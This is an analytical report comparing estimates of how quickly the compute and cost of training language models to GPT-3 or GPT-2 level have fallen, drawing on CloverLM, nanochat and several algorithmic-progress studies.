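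OPT-175B is a weaker standard than GPT-3, so a model of "OPT-175B quality" does not necessarily match GPT-3. OPT-175B scores 31.8% on MMLU, 12 points below GPT-3, though the two models are the same size and were trained on a similar number of tokens. CloverLM scores ten points higher than OPT-175B on MMLU and slightly higher on the four multiple-choice tests (69.6 against 69.0, with different scoring for ARC).

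CloverLM can also handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, half as many as OPT-175B, which limits how many worked examples fit in a prompt. It is safer to claim that LLaMA-13B broadly matches GPT-3. At CloverLM's price per FLOP, the computing to train LLaMA-13B would cost about $58,000 to $104,000, or 44 to 79 times less than Lambda's figure for GPT-3.

### Training text selected and written by other models

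To build ClimbMix, Diao and colleagues grouped web documents by meaning and discarded the groups that a quality filter rated poorly. To choose the proportions of the rest, they trained small models on different mixtures, tested them and used the results to predict better mixtures. This took 112 trials in their main experiments. The tests were PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, three of the four in CloverLM's headline average.

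The researchers tuned the mixture on separate validation questions, so the method does not give the model the test answers, but it does favour text that helps with this kind of test. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the tuned mixture beat a random one by an average of 2.9 points on the four tests that CloverLM's developers later used. If CloverLM gained as much, it would have been about four points behind GPT-3 without the tuned mixture, instead of one. Scores also rose on tests that played no part in the tuning, so some of the gain was general.

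Some test questions may also be in the training text, because copies of them circulate on the web. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), whose *Nemotron-CC* describes one of ClimbMix's two sources, say they did not remove test questions from it. They add that there is no agreed way to do so, and that removing test questions from another dataset had not lowered MMLU scores. Schultheis and colleagues nevertheless advise caution about CloverLM's strong results. GPT-3's scores have a similar weakness, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* acknowledges that web text in the model's training data caused problems with some tests.

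Later language models also wrote part of the text. Mistral NeMo 12B, a 2024 model, generated 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens by rewriting web pages. About 500 billion of those 1.9 trillion tokens were questions and answers about the pages, some multiple choice. This may help explain why CloverLM does so much better on multiple-choice questions than on recall. Two larger models rated sample documents for educational value, and Su and colleagues used the ratings to train quality filters.

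CloverLM's published cost includes none of this work. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per model parameter, so writing the 1.9 trillion tokens took at least 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, six times as much as training CloverLM. Su and colleagues also compared versions of their dataset by training models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One run took about 40 hours on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. They report more than a dozen runs, which together used more computing than training GPT-3 did.

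The estimates for GPT-3 also leave out the cost of data, and ClimbMix is free to download. Many models can use the same text, which spreads the cost of producing it. But part of CloverLM's 42-fold saving in computing depends on work that other models had already done.

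## Studies of how fast the cost of a fixed performance falls

In 2023 the investment firm ARK Invest projected the cost of training a model to GPT-3's level from two estimates, $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. The cost had fallen by roughly 70% a year between them. If it kept falling at that rate, ARK projected, such a model would cost about $30 to train in 2030.

Both prices were estimates, and nobody had paid either. Lambda calculated the $4.6 million for a hypothetical rental, and MosaicML projected the $450,000 from a scaling law. The companies published these figures 27 months apart, and using that interval instead of two years lowers the calculated fall to 64% a year. Two prices also cannot show whether the rate was steady.

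ARK's forecast would have been very different with other estimates of GPT-3's cost. With Epoch AI's estimate of $1.1 million, ARK's method has the cost falling 36% a year, to about $12,600 in 2030. With Cottier's estimate of $12 million, the cost falls 81% a year, to less than $1 in 2030.

ARK's trend implies a cost of about $3,600 in 2026. Training CloverLM cost fairly close to that, at $5,600 to $10,000, but it is much worse than GPT-3 at recalling facts. LLaMA-13B is a safer match for GPT-3, and at CloverLM's price per FLOP, training it would cost at least 16 times what the trend implies.

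### Yearly rates for GPT-3 and GPT-2

A cost that falls 67% a year drops to a third each year, or 3 times lower. The table gives the rates in this form. The GPT-3 rows all start from Lambda's estimate of $4.6 million in June 2020.

| Comparison | Total fall in cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to MosaicML's projection (2022) | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| GPT-3 to LLaMA-13B (2023) | 14 to 23 times | 2.7 to 3.2 times |
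| GPT-3 to MPT-30B (2023) | 5 to 7 times | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| GPT-3 to CloverLM (2026) | 460 to 820 times | About 3 times |
| GPT-2 (2019) to nanochat (January 2026) | 590 times | 2.5 times |

GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released the trained model, so anyone can run the same tests on it and a new model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy runs nanochat, an open project for training small language models. Its contributors compete to train a model that matches GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests, in the shortest time on eight H100 chips.

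Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation of how far the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which at $8 per chip-hour comes to about $43,000. In January 2026 nanochat passed GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours, for about $73. The $43,000 is a rental price, like Lambda's figure for GPT-3, but this comparison is between two models that were actually trained, with the same target score.

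A week later the record was 2.76 hours, according to nanochat's leaderboard, after Karpathy switched to 8-bit arithmetic and made the model process more text between parameter updates. By 14 March it was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, an automatic summary of the project's code. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $40, which raises the rate of decline since 2019 to a factor of 2.7 a year. The changes to the training run included a switch to ClimbMix, the text collection used to train CloverLM.

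ARK's $30 for a GPT-3-level model in 2030 is therefore less than it cost to reach GPT-2's level in March 2026.

### How much came from cheaper computing

Between GPT-3 and CloverLM, the price per FLOP fell each year by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7, and the number of FLOP fell by a factor of 1.9.

Comparing GPT-3 with OPT-175B, Meta's copy of it, comes close to isolating the fall in price. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million, excluding time lost to failures, compared with $5.3 million to rent the chips to train GPT-3 two years earlier. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 1.8 a year.

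Most of this kind of saving comes from replacing old chips with new ones, since the rental price of any one chip falls more slowly. MosaicML charged $5.00 an hour for an H100 in June 2023, Lambda charged about $3.44 in 2024, and Karpathy paid about $3.00 in January 2026. The price fell 40% in two and a half years, or by a factor of 1.2 a year, though MosaicML's price included its training software.

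*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a blog post, breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 over a shorter period. In 2024 Karpathy trained a model to match GPT-2 for $672, about one-seventieth of the original cost. The post attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of about 3 to using fewer FLOP, because the training text was better and was not repeated many times. It attributes the remaining factor of a little over 2 to higher utilisation and similar improvements. OpenAI never said how many times it went through GPT-2's training text, and the post notes that some of its numbers could be off by a factor of four.

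Utilisation can't keep rising for long, because it can't exceed 100%. The post also examines a contest to train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Between 2024 and 2026, nearly all the speedup came from using fewer FLOP, and everything else contributed a factor of only 1.1.

### Less computing for the same loss

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on standard collections of Wikipedia articles or news text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra text:

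effective parameters = N × e^(at)

effective tokens = D × e^(bt)

Here t is time in years, and a and b are the rates of progress. Computing is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the computing needed for a given loss shrinks by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3.

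Training CloverLM took 42 times less computing than training GPT-3, which is a halving about every 13 months, near the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval. If the computing needed had halved every 8.4 months, the saving would have been more than 300-fold by 2026, and matching GPT-3 would have taken about an eighth of the computing CloverLM used. The comparison is inexact because Ho and colleagues measured loss, while CloverLM's claim to match GPT-3 rests on test scores.

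Their interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But a company with better methods may also choose to train larger models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the computing. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho later called this objection, raised by the researcher Parker Whitfill, "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He wrote that progress could be as much as nine times slower than his paper had estimated. The article also uses updated data to give a wider interval for the original estimate, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

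Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which method each model uses. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. The savings also overlapped, so the improvements together cut computing by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would have given.

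The large gains depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design used in GPT-3 and most later language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rebalancing of parameters and text contributed a factor of 3.7.

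That leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so by this estimate later improvements could have cut the computing needed to train it by at most a factor of about 10. The gain from rebalancing was probably smaller for GPT-3, since the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a reduction of 39%, a factor of 1.6.

CloverLM's 42-fold saving is much larger than this. Part of the gap is due to CloverLM's weaker results on some tests. Part may be due to better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of their total because they considered the published estimates of up to a threefold gain too uncertain. Their experiments are also seriously limited, since the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and the results for large models are extrapolations.

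The contest with the 124-million-parameter model supports the idea that progress is slow at small scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that, with the model's size and training text held fixed, the computing needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 a year since 2019. Including gains from choosing and using text better raises the factor to about 2.2 a year.

### Less computing for the same test score

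Studies that use test scores usually find faster progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with scores adjusted so that guessing gets zero.

The researchers tracked the smallest amount of computing that had produced a score of 15%. Among major developers, it fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP (less than half of what GPT-3 took) to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (a third of what CloverLM took). Among all developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. A major developer's model first reached 15% in January 2023, so the amount fell at least 6-fold a year among major developers and about 60-fold a year among all developers.

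Progress that all developers shared was much slower. Mertens and colleagues estimated it by comparing models from different periods while controlling for compute and developer. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024, or by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. They estimated how much extra compute raises capability by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training recipe. They counted any further improvement in newer models as algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 6 a year for the most capable models and 9 a year for the most efficient ones.

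Both rates depend heavily on the model family used to estimate the value of extra computing. For the most capable models, the rate is 5 times a year using Meta's first LLaMA family, 4 using LLaMA 2 and 20 using LLaMA 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried a more direct method, which tracks the computing used by models of similar capability over time. Epoch AI lists the central estimate from this method as 10 times a year, with individual results from 2 to 400.

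*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest of the well-known rates. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computing than any before them. On the median line, the computing needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the lines he trusted most was a factor of 57 a year.

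OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used these and other OpenAI models to estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed performance falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

### Why the rates range from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the range of published estimates as a 3-fold to 60-fold fall in cost per year. The estimates measure different things, as the table shows.

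| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Fall in computing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124-million-parameter contest | Loss, model size and text | 2019–2026 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-3 to CloverLM | Similar scores on some tests | 2020–2026 | 1.9 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | 3.5 times |
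| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Score on a combined scale | To 2025 | 6 to 9 times |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model | MMLU-Pro score of 15% | 2023–2025 | 6 to 60 times |
| Scher | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16 to 57 times |

The rate depends heavily on the choice of score. Scher's individual lines fall by a factor of between 2 and about 30,000 a year. The slowest is based on two models released five weeks apart, and the fastest covers only seven months. He gave the slowest no weight in his average, but he gave the fastest one of the larger weights, which pulled the average up. The median of 16 is therefore more reliable.

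Tracking the most efficient model also gives a faster rate of decline than tracking typical ones. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, and after adjusting for release date, the most efficient tenth of models made at least 41 times better use of computing than the least efficient tenth. Among hundreds of models, the most efficient will usually be exceptional. It may also have been trained with the test in mind, in which case it may be less capable than its score suggests.

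When a small model learns from a larger one, the usual FLOP count covers only the small model. DistilBERT, an example in Epoch AI's article, kept 97% of the performance of an older model, BERT, with 3% of the training computing, but it could do so only because BERT already existed. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to have learned this way, while Mertens and colleagues treated learning from a stronger model as one source of a company's advantage. CloverLM is a mild case, since another model wrote part of its training text.

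The estimated rate also depends on the starting model. A commenter on Scher's post objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had used a lot of computing for their level, which made later models look like a bigger improvement. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the average fell from 57 to 44 times a year while the median stayed at 16. GPT-3 also used more computing than its level required, because OpenAI trained it on too little text for its size. Some of the fall in cost since 2020 comes from correcting that mistake, which developers can do only once.

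Gundlach and colleagues argue that the benefits of better methods grow with scale. If so, no single rate of decline applies to all models, and estimates for the largest models would overstate how quickly a model of GPT-3's level gets cheaper. Scher's lines all start in March 2023 or later, with models well above GPT-3's level.

Most single-number estimates are in the lower part of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of a factor of about 4 a year. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's article is higher, at a factor of 10 a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but it includes training done after the base model is built.

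In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combined four estimates into a rate of 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling cost of running models, the quantity he needed for the paper. The other three estimates concern training: the halving time from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that does not depend on scale, and an older result for image recognition. Averaged the same way, these three alone give about 2 times a year, close to the 1.9 between GPT-3 and CloverLM.
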